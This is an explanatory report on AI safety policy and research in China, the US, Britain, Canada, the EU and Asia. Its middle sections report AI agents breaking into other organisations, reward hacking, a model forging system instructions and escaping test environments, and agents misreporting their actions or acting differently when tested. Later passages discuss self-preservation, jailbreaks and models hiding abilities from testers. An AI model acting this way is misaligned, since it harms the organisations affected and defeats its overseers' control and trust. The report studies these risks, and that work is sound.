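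The index favours companies that talk about their work. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those ten is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Among the Chinese companies, only Z.ai did. Other indicators credit companies for taking part in G7 or European Union schemes, but the indicators don't include the Chinese industry's own safety pledge. A careful but secretive Chinese company would get a poor grade. On the American side, OpenAI's C doesn't account for its agents breaking into other companies, because the institute stopped collecting evidence a month before that happened.

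### Promises made and promises weakened

The Chinese pledge dates from December 2024. Its 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), according to the China Media Project. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the pledge closely resembles the commitments AI companies made at the Seoul summit earlier that year, and that both promise red-teaming to identify severe threats. Concordia AI reports that 13 Chinese companies have also signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, under an initiative of China's AI Industry Alliance.

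Critics doubt that the signatories of the 2024 pledge meant the same thing by "safety" as the companies in Seoul. Whether or not they did, a year and a half later DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had still not published a framework specifying which test results would make them stop. A company can easily promise to look for severe threats if outsiders never learn what it finds.

ByteDance has since put people and money into the work. In October 2026 its research unit, Seed, set up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* reports that the department's head answers directly to the head of Seed. The department takes over Seed's responsible AI team and some staff from its chatbot team. It will write rules for how models should behave, build tests and safeguards, and prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Chinese developers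 had mostly left such work to their compliance departments, and Seed is reportedly the first frontier laboratory in China with a separate department for it.

Seed also began recruiting ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, and promised the department computing power comparable to what its frontier-model teams get, according to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. OpenAI made a similar promise to its superalignment team, but dissolved the team within a year. Ten jobs are few for a company of ByteDance's size, but hiring researchers costs more than signing a pledge, so it is a stronger sign of interest.

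American companies, by contrast, have retreated from pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain red lines. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped theirs. Anthropic's was the best known. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models improve, used to require it to pause development if those safeguards weren't ready. Under a rewritten version, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

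A reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped while its rivals carried on, a less careful company might reach the dangerous capability first, and Anthropic would have lost its influence for nothing. But the old pledge was valuable because it applied even when keeping it would put Anthropic at a serious disadvantage. The new one applies only when Anthropic is comfortably ahead, which is when pausing would hurt it least. If every company adopts the same condition and the race is close, none of them will have to pause. The reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" but still gave Anthropic the highest grade of the nine.

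It would be unfair to treat this as evidence that Chinese companies are more reliable, because the three in the index had no published framework and so no such pledge to weaken.

### Who holds a model back?

In 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software and written programs to exploit them. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds.

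OpenAI made a different choice and released GPT‑5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, Britain's AI Security Institute judged the model similar to Mythos, if slightly worse, at carrying out a cyberattack. The two companies work in the same city under the same laws, so nationality can't explain why they treated nearly the same ability so differently.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM‑5.2 in the weeks after Fable 5's suspension, while American officials were still debating how to release Fable 5 safely. Users found that GLM‑5.2 could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as an agent, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Z.ai seems to have become more cautious since then. In September Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's next model, GLM‑5.3, though the protection from a staged release ends once the weights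 are out. In October Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had curbed the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks.

### Incidents, and who hears of them

The Hugging Face break-in was one of several American incidents in 2026. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. No Chinese company has reported anything comparable.

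Colville, now at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, looked for similar cases in the technical papers that Chinese companies published in 2026. Every company he examined was struggling with reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task as intended, as the boat did when it went in circles collecting points. For example, an agent taking a test may look up the answers online instead of working them out.

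DeepSeek gave the most detail, reporting that its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub although the company had blocked other ways of getting there, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. This is unusually candid for a company with a D- for information sharing. Xiaomi and Z.ai also described agents that used their network access to search for answers outside the test. Moonshot said Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early testing. MiniMax has written openly about reward hacking in mathematical proofs, but not about whether its agents try to leave their test environments.

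A June paper from Alibaba's Qwen team on how to reward coding agents reliably goes further, calling reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation" towards an imperfect objective. If that is correct, fixing one trick at a time won't end the problem, because the model will find another with more training. Developers can still improve the objective as they discover its faults, or stop training before the model learns to exploit those that remain. The Qwen team's diagnosis is very close to what Western alignment researchers have long said about imperfect rewards.

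In late September another Alibaba group compared Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, and found that Z.ai's GLM‑5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its test environment to get answers. Alibaba competes with Z.ai, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking, but the group admitted that its own model also tried. It did not measure how often the attempts succeeded.

None of the papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming another organisation. Colville adds that no outside evaluator has shown this either. The qualifier "properly secured" matters because in August the American start-up Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 in a badly configured environment that let it reach a list of selected websites, and the model went straight to GitHub. Chinese agents may so far have been less capable of serious break-ins, or had fewer opportunities.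 A Chinese company may also have had such an incident and not disclosed it.

Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and the United States has no comprehensive federal law requiring public disclosure either. The countries differ more in how else the news might get out. The public first heard about the July break-in from the victim, Hugging Face, not from OpenAI. In August, METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on it alongside OpenAI's, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Colville thinks a victim in China would be less likely to speak publicly.

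He also describes how Z.ai published a list of software flaws that GLM‑5.3 had found, then removed it. Z.ai now says it will publish future findings through state databases. Keeping a flaw secret until someone has fixed it can be sensible, but Z.ai had claimed to list only flaws that were already public. Counting disclosed incidents could therefore make a country look more dangerous because its companies disclose more.

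### What independent testers find

Outsiders can avoid some of these problems by testing the models themselves. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an early report from Concordia AI's monitoring platform, found that OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Cyber risk in DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and then declined. The result is more persuasive because Concordia AI is based in Beijing and has no obvious reason to flatter American companies.

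The same report found that the highest risk score recorded so far had risen over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Because a record doesn't fall when later models score lower, these percentages show how much worse the riskiest model has become, not whether the typical model is getting worse. Concordia AI reported a much steeper rise in August 2026 and added that several models had crossed what it called a key threshold.

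CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek's models were on average twelve times as vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) as comparable American models. A Stanford analysis, described in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*, cites this result and says there is "some evidence" that Chinese developers focus less on AI safety. Independent confirmation would be useful because CAISI has an interest in competition with China, although Concordia AI's early results point the same way.

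The finding may also be out of date. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, tested DeepSeek's 4.1 version in 2026 and found large improvements over earlier models, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. The model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas, but in some cases it prioritized finishing its task over following the restrictions it was given. Global Times is a state-linked newspaper, and Fangcun earns its money from AI safety, but neither fact gives the newspaper a clear reason to report that last problem.

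### The dispute over open weights

The largest difference in company practice is that leading Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, while American companies keep their strongest models on their own servers. Chinese companies dominate open models, as Chan points out in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the dangers of Chinese AI to the United States, counts at least seven Chinese developers that have released the weights of powerful models. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can watch for misuse and block dangerous customers, but it cannot do either for copies that other people run.

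Defenders of open release reply that it lets anyone look for faults. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, says that outsiders have only limited access to the inner workings of closed models, and that open weights give them more to examine. This is an advantage over a system card that readers have to take on trust. But outsiders get that access only once the model is public, whereas Britain's institute tested American models while their makers could still hold them back. Ideally, a company would let outsiders examine the weights before deciding whether to publish them.

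A second defence is that companies can reasonably publish the weights of models that aren't the most capable. Moonshot itself says Kimi K3 is not at the frontier, so Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argues that it probably lacks the dangerous cyber abilities of Mythos. Attackers gain little from a model if they could already get a better one elsewhere.

This defence gets weaker as all models improve, because the harm a model can do depends on its abilities, not its rank. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leaders. If that gap holds, an ability that Anthropic considers too dangerous to release will be available for anyone to download within about half a year. Companies and governments could use those months to repair the software that the new models can break into, and whether open release is acceptable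 depends largely on whether they finish in time. Half a year may be enough to fix a web browser, but no similar repair exists for the danger of people knowing how to make a pathogen.

Safety is also rarely the main reason for deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run short of computing power, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. With open weights, other companies can run the model on their own machines, spreading Moonshot's technology even when Moonshot can't serve more customers itself. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* lists benefits for Beijing such as foreign goodwill and the use of Chinese technology in workflows around the world, and concludes that officials could accept the risk of publishing the weights of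 DeepSeek V4, GLM‑5.2 and Kimi K3.

These incentives can change, and some Chinese companies already keep models closed. Alibaba did so with Qwen‑3.7, according to Colville's newsletter, AI Under Heaven. The newsletter adds that Xi's slogan in Shanghai, usually understood as support for open source, refers broadly to sharing research and technology and doesn't guarantee that frontier models will stay open.

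A company that took the risk seriously could retrain a model to remove its safeguards, as an attacker would, and then measure how much harm it could do. It would withhold the weights if the results were bad. Some Chinese developers may already do this privately, but people deciding whether to trust their open models cannot tell, because the developers have published too little.

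## What do Britain, Canada and the European Union support?

Britain pays for alignment research and tests frontier models, but it can't force a company to give it access to a model. The European Union can demand access and fine a developer that neglects the risk of losing control of AI, but it has no well-known equivalent of Britain's fund for alignment research. Canada supports research, partly through the British fund. France has to apply EU law, but its governments have often seemed more worried about falling behind in AI than about losing control of it.

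### A laboratory inside the British government

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), not a regulator. According to its *About* page, it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from the AI industry, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ.

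According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, and several other national institutes use it.

The October 2026 budget gave AISI another £120 million. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, doesn't state how many years the money covers. Spread over four years, it would raise the institute's annual budget by nearly half, and over two years it would almost double it. The same budget put £165 million into biosecurity and £130 million into two cyber defence projects. Most of the new security money is for protecting against misuse and attack, although better network defences would also help against an AI agent that had escaped from its developer.

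### Access by consent

No law requires developers to share a model with AISI before release, so the institute depends on their goodwill, which looked uncertain in September 2026. Anthropic had not given the institute the latest version of its Mythos model or explained why, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic had refused twice within a month to submit a model for testing.

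The Trump administration soon dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days. Even in that short time, a developer could launch a model, and a warning is much less useful once the public is using the model.

A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Developers might delay their British launches, and the law could not stop the US government from forbidding them to share an unreleased model. But it would prevent a company from quietly skipping the test while still selling to British customers.

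So far the British government has mostly asked for action rather than required it. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. The institute said of current safety techniques that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It believed AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, but said it was highly uncertain about this.

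Burnham told a parliamentary committee the next day that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants other countries to agree that AI should do what people want and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. This describes both alignment and control in ordinary words. He also wants independent experts to check how developers manage the risks, but he only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help. On the same occasion, his government promised to pass a bill on cyberattacks against essential services, which would not require anyone to align a model.

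### What changed with the name

The institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, four months before the American centre dropped "safety" from its name. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. He said it would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

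The institute still lists alignment as a research area after the renaming, along with control, which it describes as overseeing AI systems that may be "somewhat misaligned". It also studies whether models can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* covers a £5 million programme launched soon after the renaming. In it, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, still names human oversight of autonomous systems among the urgent problems. The institute's largest alignment programme came later, in July 2025.

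The new name does affect how the institute describes the problem. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, applicants for alignment grants must address either how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", even if they try to, or how to design systems that don't try in the first place. A chatbot that flatters its users is misaligned, but research on that flattery would not obviously qualify. However, a government that regards misaligned AI as a security threat may find it easier to justify funding alignment research.

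### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a fund that AISI runs for researchers outside the institute, began with over £15 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

By early 2026 the total had reached £27 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 42 countries, 101 reached the second stage and 60 were funded. That works out to an average grant of about £450,000 and a success rate of roughly one in 13. The number of applications suggests that a lack of money was holding the field back, though some applicants may have relabelled existing work, as researchers often do when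 a new fund opens.

The projects come from fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make training more predictable. Ordinary training resembles a ball rolling downhill and losing speed until it stops in a valley that is hard to predict. In their method, the ball keeps its energy and continues to move, and the time it spends in each region follows a known probability distribution. If the method works on large models, developers who know which solutions are aligned might be able to steer training towards them.

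Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember. Suppose an assistant learns over many conversations which arguments persuade a particular user. Making it forget them could prevent it from manipulating her, but would also make it less helpful. People can't choose to forget in this way, so existing economic theory barely covers it.

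Much of this research takes place outside Britain, and much of its funding isn't British public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. AISI tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so it has a reason not to offend two of its donors. This conflict of interest is limited because their contributions go to outside researchers, not to the testers' salaries. It would be easier to assess the conflict if AISI published how much each partner gives, including the British state.

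When AISI announced the grants, it promised to open another round in the summer. Its *The Alignment Project* page now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would probably not mind, because they warn AISI against becoming a research funder and think it should use its scarce technical staff for work nobody else could do. But few other funders have both money for alignment and specialists who can tell a promising proposal from a fashionable one. Doctoral students also need several years of funding, so a fund that opens once is of limited use for training new researchers.

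### Canada: researchers more than testers

Canada announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That is C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget. The institute shares the initials CAISI with the American centre's former name, which causes some confusion. Part of the money funds university research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and part funds projects at the government's National Research Council.

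CIFAR's programme also works with the British fund. Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, reports that four Canadian researchers received grants through this collaboration, including its own Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang. A small country benefits from such an arrangement because it can use AISI's reviewers and advisers without hiring its own, but it depends on Britain to decide whether there will be another round.

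Canada's influence on the subject owes a lot to Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. He founded Mila, a large academic AI institute in Montréal. Safety is only one of Mila's research areas, but its staff helped AISI run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. He also sits on AISI's advisory board.

In 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, with about $30 million from donors. It has since received an Alignment Project grant for what it calls Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without having goals of its own, unlike the agents most companies are building. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a checker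 with its own aims might approve false hypotheses to achieve them. The system also records where its information comes from, to help it distinguish facts from opinions.

The idea is attractive because it would remove a cause of loss of control instead of containing the effects. But customers want agents, and a company that sold only a cautious adviser would probably lose business. Bengio responds that Scientist AI could supervise other companies' agents, estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high. It would then have to understand plans made by systems that may be more capable than itself. The written reasoning may also not match what happens inside the model, so people who read it could still be misled.

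Canada has had less success passing AI legislation. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session.

### Europe regulates a product

EU law treats AI largely as a product that must be safe before it goes on sale. Under the AI Act of 2024, the makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to assess the risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee and stop the system. The Act also protects fundamental rights, so some organisations that use these systems will have to consider how the systems affect the people being judged. This approach may partly explain why "safety" so often appears near "health" in the EU's official texts.

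Product safety law usually starts from a product's purpose. A general-purpose model can be used to write poems or attack a network, so the EU's AI Act gives developers of such models separate duties, which have applied since August 2025. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

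The Act's preamble covers loss of control in substance, though the article that sets out these duties doesn't mention it. The preamble's list of risks that deserve attention includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. A code of practice from July 2025, which Bengio helped to draft, is more explicit. Developers who sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: loss of control, large-scale manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must decide in advance how much risk they would accept, and send a report to the EU's AI Office before they release a model. If a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems, they have five days to report it. Anthropic's proposal for American law would have allowed 15 days for serious security incidents.

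Companies that don't sign the voluntary code must still meet the duties in the Act. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, checks that developers meet these duties. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Only some of the office's staff work on dangerous models, because it also does work such as writing guidance and encouraging European companies to use AI.

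Even with these powers in place, a developer could do everything the code requires and still release a model that deceives its testers, if AISI is right that no one has reliable evidence that safety techniques will work on much stronger systems. How far the duties apply to a model that a company uses only internally is also debatable. A system that helps to build its successor might first become dangerous during such internal use.

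The EU funds some relevant research. Its Horizon Europe programme has supported ELSA, a network of universities and companies that works on secure and safe AI, including robustness and privacy. In 2025 the AI Office also advertised contracts worth about €9 million for help in assessing systemic risks, including one specifically on loss of control. But a researcher with a new idea for aligning models, rather than for assessing their risks, would have to compete for general science grants or apply for British funding.

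### France and the fear of falling behind

France has AI safety institutions, but also some of Europe's most determined opponents of strict rules. In January 2025 the government set up INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. It links existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and Inria, the public computer science institute, and has no separate legal status. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, lists one of its two lead writers at Inria and a chapter lead at SaferAI, a nonprofit with French roots that rates companies' risk management. Another nonprofit, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, helped organise an international appeal in September 2025 for red lines on AI.

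The French government's priorities have often differed. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in proposing codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the models behind chatbots. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron promoted €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. That July, the head of Mistral, France's leading AI developer, joined more than 40 other European executives in asking the EU to delay parts of the Act for two years. Mistral still signed the code of practice a few weeks later.

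The French position has a serious argument behind it. Countries without a frontier developer have little say in how others build AI, and they may lose access to it, as Britain did for 17 days, when the US government changes its mind. A strong European company would give Europeans more control over the technology. But controlling a supplier does not ensure that anyone can control its models. Another competitor could also make it harder for companies to slow down together. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, so its success would not obviously make AI safer.

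### Paying, testing and requiring

| | Does the state pay for alignment research? | Does it test frontier models? | Must companies manage loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes, at AISI and through grants | Yes, when developers agree | No |
| Canada | Yes, on a smaller scale | Mainly in joint exercises with other institutes | No, its AI bill lapsed |
| European Union | Some related research, but no well-known alignment fund | It can demand access | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
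| France | Some, through public research bodies | INESIA coordinates evaluation | Yes, under EU law |

Suppose an American company finishes a model that hides its abilities during tests. AISI might discover this if the company gave it access to the model, but it could only advise against release. The European Commission could keep the model off the European market, but it would first have to learn about the problem, and it relies heavily on the developer's own reports. Neither could stop the company from using the model internally in the United States.

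## How is alignment taken up in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Africa and Latin America?

The governments of Japan, South Korea and Singapore mostly support alignment in its most modest sense. Their institutes test whether existing models do what people want, often in local languages or on ordinary office tasks. Research on controlling systems much more capable than people is rarer, and in Japan much of it comes from a volunteer network. India's government links AI safety to inclusion and development. Small programmes in Africa and Latin America train researchers, but no large survey shows what AI researchers there think about alignment.

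All four Asian governments have an AI safety institute.

| Country | Where the institute sits | Staff or money |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | IPA, a state technology agency | About 30 staff in March 2026 |
| South Korea | ETRI, a state research institute | 8 ETRI staff at first, about 30 planned |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the whole centre |
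| India | A network of universities and other bodies | About ₹20 crore ($2.5 million) over five years for "safe and trusted AI" |

The two sums aren't directly comparable, because Singapore's also covers research on privacy and other kinds of digital trust. India's is about 0.2% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget, a national programme that spends far more on computing power and start-ups.

### Japan: guides for companies

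Japan's AI safety institute, J-AISI, opened in February 2024. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety as a "human-centric" state that combines safety and fairness with privacy, security and transparency. The aim is to reduce physical, psychological and economic risks to society. The definition doesn't mention loss of control, though a model deceiving its developers might count as a failure of transparency.

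Much of J-AISI's work helps companies use AI with fewer accidents. It has published guides to testing models, managing data and appointing a chief AI officer. In September 2025 it released a free testing tool because companies found it hard to turn the guides into test questions. More than 30 organisations have joined its trials in fields such as robotics and health care.

Partner institutions also do research. According to J-AISI (2025), the communications institute NICT works on checking models' answers against the web, and the National Institute of Informatics (NII) runs a large experiment in which people evaluate AI safety. NII also developed AnswerCarefully, a set of sensitive questions that several countries later used in joint tests.

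J-AISI (2026) lists 12 ministries and agencies, including the defence ministry, and five other public bodies that take part in the institute. J-AISI admits that having so many partners, each with its own rules on information, makes it hard to act quickly, and that limits on civil servants' pay make it hard to recruit. J-AISI counts about 200 staff at Britain's institute and about 60 each at the American centre and the EU's AI Office. A cabinet plan from December 2025 calls for roughly doubling J-AISI's staff immediately. J-AISI wants to start evaluating how people could abuse frontier models, which would bring its work closer to that of Britain's institute.

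### Living with AI if control fails

Japan's best-known alignment group outside government is the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN). One of its founders, Ryota Kanai, runs the company Araya, which held a two-day conference in 2023 with the British AI safety company Conjecture. They planned it for 30 to 40 people and hoped to interest Japanese researchers in alignment, according to *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*. A year later, ALIGN's chair, Takahashi (2024), counted about 100 active members in its online workspace. A separate group, AI Safety 東京 (AI Safety Tokyo), has run since January 2023 and holds a weekly seminar.

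Hiroshi Yamakawa, a director of ALIGN and a researcher at the University of Tokyo, studies how people could live with AI they can't fully control. *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (Yamakawa, 2025) starts from the familiar concern that an advanced AI may try to preserve itself and escape human control, because it can pursue almost any goal better if it continues to exist. Yamakawa then suggests that such systems might converge on benevolent values under certain conditions. This is the weakest step in the argument, since an AI could understand benevolence without caring about it.

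In June 2025 Yamakawa published *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* and invited people to endorse its view that humans and AIs should live in symbiosis and protect each other's well-being. He contrasts this view with a Western emphasis on guardrails and alignment, and appeals to a Japanese tradition of welcoming robots and other non-human beings as companions.

One reader objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require people to solve alignment or control first. A defender replied that the manifesto doesn't imply equality, and that it encourages people to look for ways to preserve some human flourishing even if control fails. The announcement does call for "equal coexistence with AI", although the sentence people sign doesn't mention equality. The defender's version is easier to accept because it treats coexistence as a fallback, but even a fallback needs an AI that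 is willing to protect people, so it can't replace alignment altogether. Yamakawa (2026) announced in *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"* that ALIGN now has a chapter for this work.

The Japanese state also funds research on coexistence, but seems to mean something more modest by the term. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Symbiotic AI Fundamentals* programme aims to help several people and several AI systems work together reliably, fairly and safely. A team could contribute by building a better meeting assistant without thinking about superintelligence.

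Japanese culture may help explain why Yamakawa's language appeals to some people, but it's a poor guide to Japanese research as a whole. Kadoi, who writes on the alignment forum LessWrong, links the hope of friendship with AI to animated science fiction and to Japan's animistic and polytheistic background. But J-AISI's guides deal with data quality and cyberattacks, not companionship. Three of the manifesto's nine early signatories work in the United States, and one of its closest parallels, Zeng Yi's "super co-alignment", comes from Beijing.

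### South Korea: testing models and agents

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. According to an extract in slides by Korea AISI (2025), the country's AI safety institute exists to protect people's lives, bodies and property from risks connected with AI. The institute's own list of risks that need national management is closer to frontier safety. Its *AI Safety Assessment* gives the examples of models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight.

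The institute doesn't regulate anyone. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, promised that it would not obstruct Korean companies' expansion abroad, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* lists the heads of AI centres at KAIST and Seoul National University among the guests at the institute's launch. ETRI, the institute's parent body, also led more than five years of work on an international standard for testing AI systems.

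In December 2025 South Korea's science ministry published the country's first safety evaluation of a Korean model, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. According to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025), Kanana scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral's Mistral 0.3, though these were easy comparisons because both models dated from 2024. Money Today (2026) describes South Korea as a leader in publicising test results, while the American and British institutes have tested leading models before release. Published results are more useful to a company choosing a model, but testing before release gives the developer time to fix faults.

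*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test with Singapore of three AI agents on 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees and handling refunds. Nobody attacked the agents or tried to trick them. Each country built its own version of the test, with mock databases and email and a second model playing the user. In one scenario, the agent had to pass on a departing employee's work notes without revealing sensitive information from the same files.

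None of the agents acted correctly and safely throughout. They often finished a task but looked at information they didn't need, or sent it to the wrong person.

An agent can look safe simply because it fails early. For example, six of a task's ten safety criteria might concern what the agent puts in an email. If it never sends the email, the testers mark those six as not applicable, and the agent can score 100% by meeting the other four. Baek and colleagues therefore also recorded how often a criterion didn't apply.

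Some agents' claims didn't match their actions, and some behaved as if they knew they were in a simulation. Researchers who worry about deceptive AI look for the same signs, so a test about office privacy can also produce evidence relevant to human control of AI.

### Singapore's list of research priorities

Singapore has contributed to alignment largely by bringing foreign researchers together. More than 100 people from 11 countries met there in April 2025 to agree on what safety researchers should study. An eight-member committee had drafted a list from existing research agendas, and the participants commented on it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from the meeting, groups the priorities into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and correcting systems after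 release.

Tegmark and colleagues define safe AI as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure", and alignment as making AI meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values". They add that current work tends to emphasise behaviour. This is a limitation, because a model can behave well in tests while pursuing the wrong goal, as the coin-collecting agent did.

They also explain why competitors might share some of this research. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange safety information, because a crash hurts both. AI developers could similarly share methods for evaluating risk without giving away much of an advantage. The comparison works less well for techniques that also make a model more useful, such as training it to follow instructions.

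The 2026 edition, by Casper, Mindermann and others, added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because attempts to prevent harm had not been enough. The new priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to check AI systems that companies use to supervise other AI systems.

A consensus document shows what all the participants could accept, but not how much each one cares about it. The 2025 list of contributors included nobody from an Indian or African institution. The 2026 list included an official from India's IT ministry and Stephanie Kasaon, who had also worked on the joint multilingual tests. The local contributors came from several universities and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a community of safety researchers.

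### Are models as safe in Kiswahili as in English?

Developers train and test models mostly in English, so a safeguard may not work in other languages. *All Languages Matter* (2023), an early study of ten languages, found that models were significantly less safe in the other languages than in English. A simple change to the prompt could reduce ChatGPT's unsafe answers in those languages by 42%.

Singapore's institute then led a larger exercise with partners including Japan, South Korea and Kenya. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The researchers used 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and translated most of them into nine other languages. People who knew each language then judged whether the answers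 were acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Scores in most other languages were slightly lower than in English, within about 10 to 15 percentage points. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. Some of the largest differences between the two models, up to 31 points, were in Kiswahili. On privacy, however, scores were lower in English than in several other languages, so safeguards don't simply weaken as a language gets less common online.

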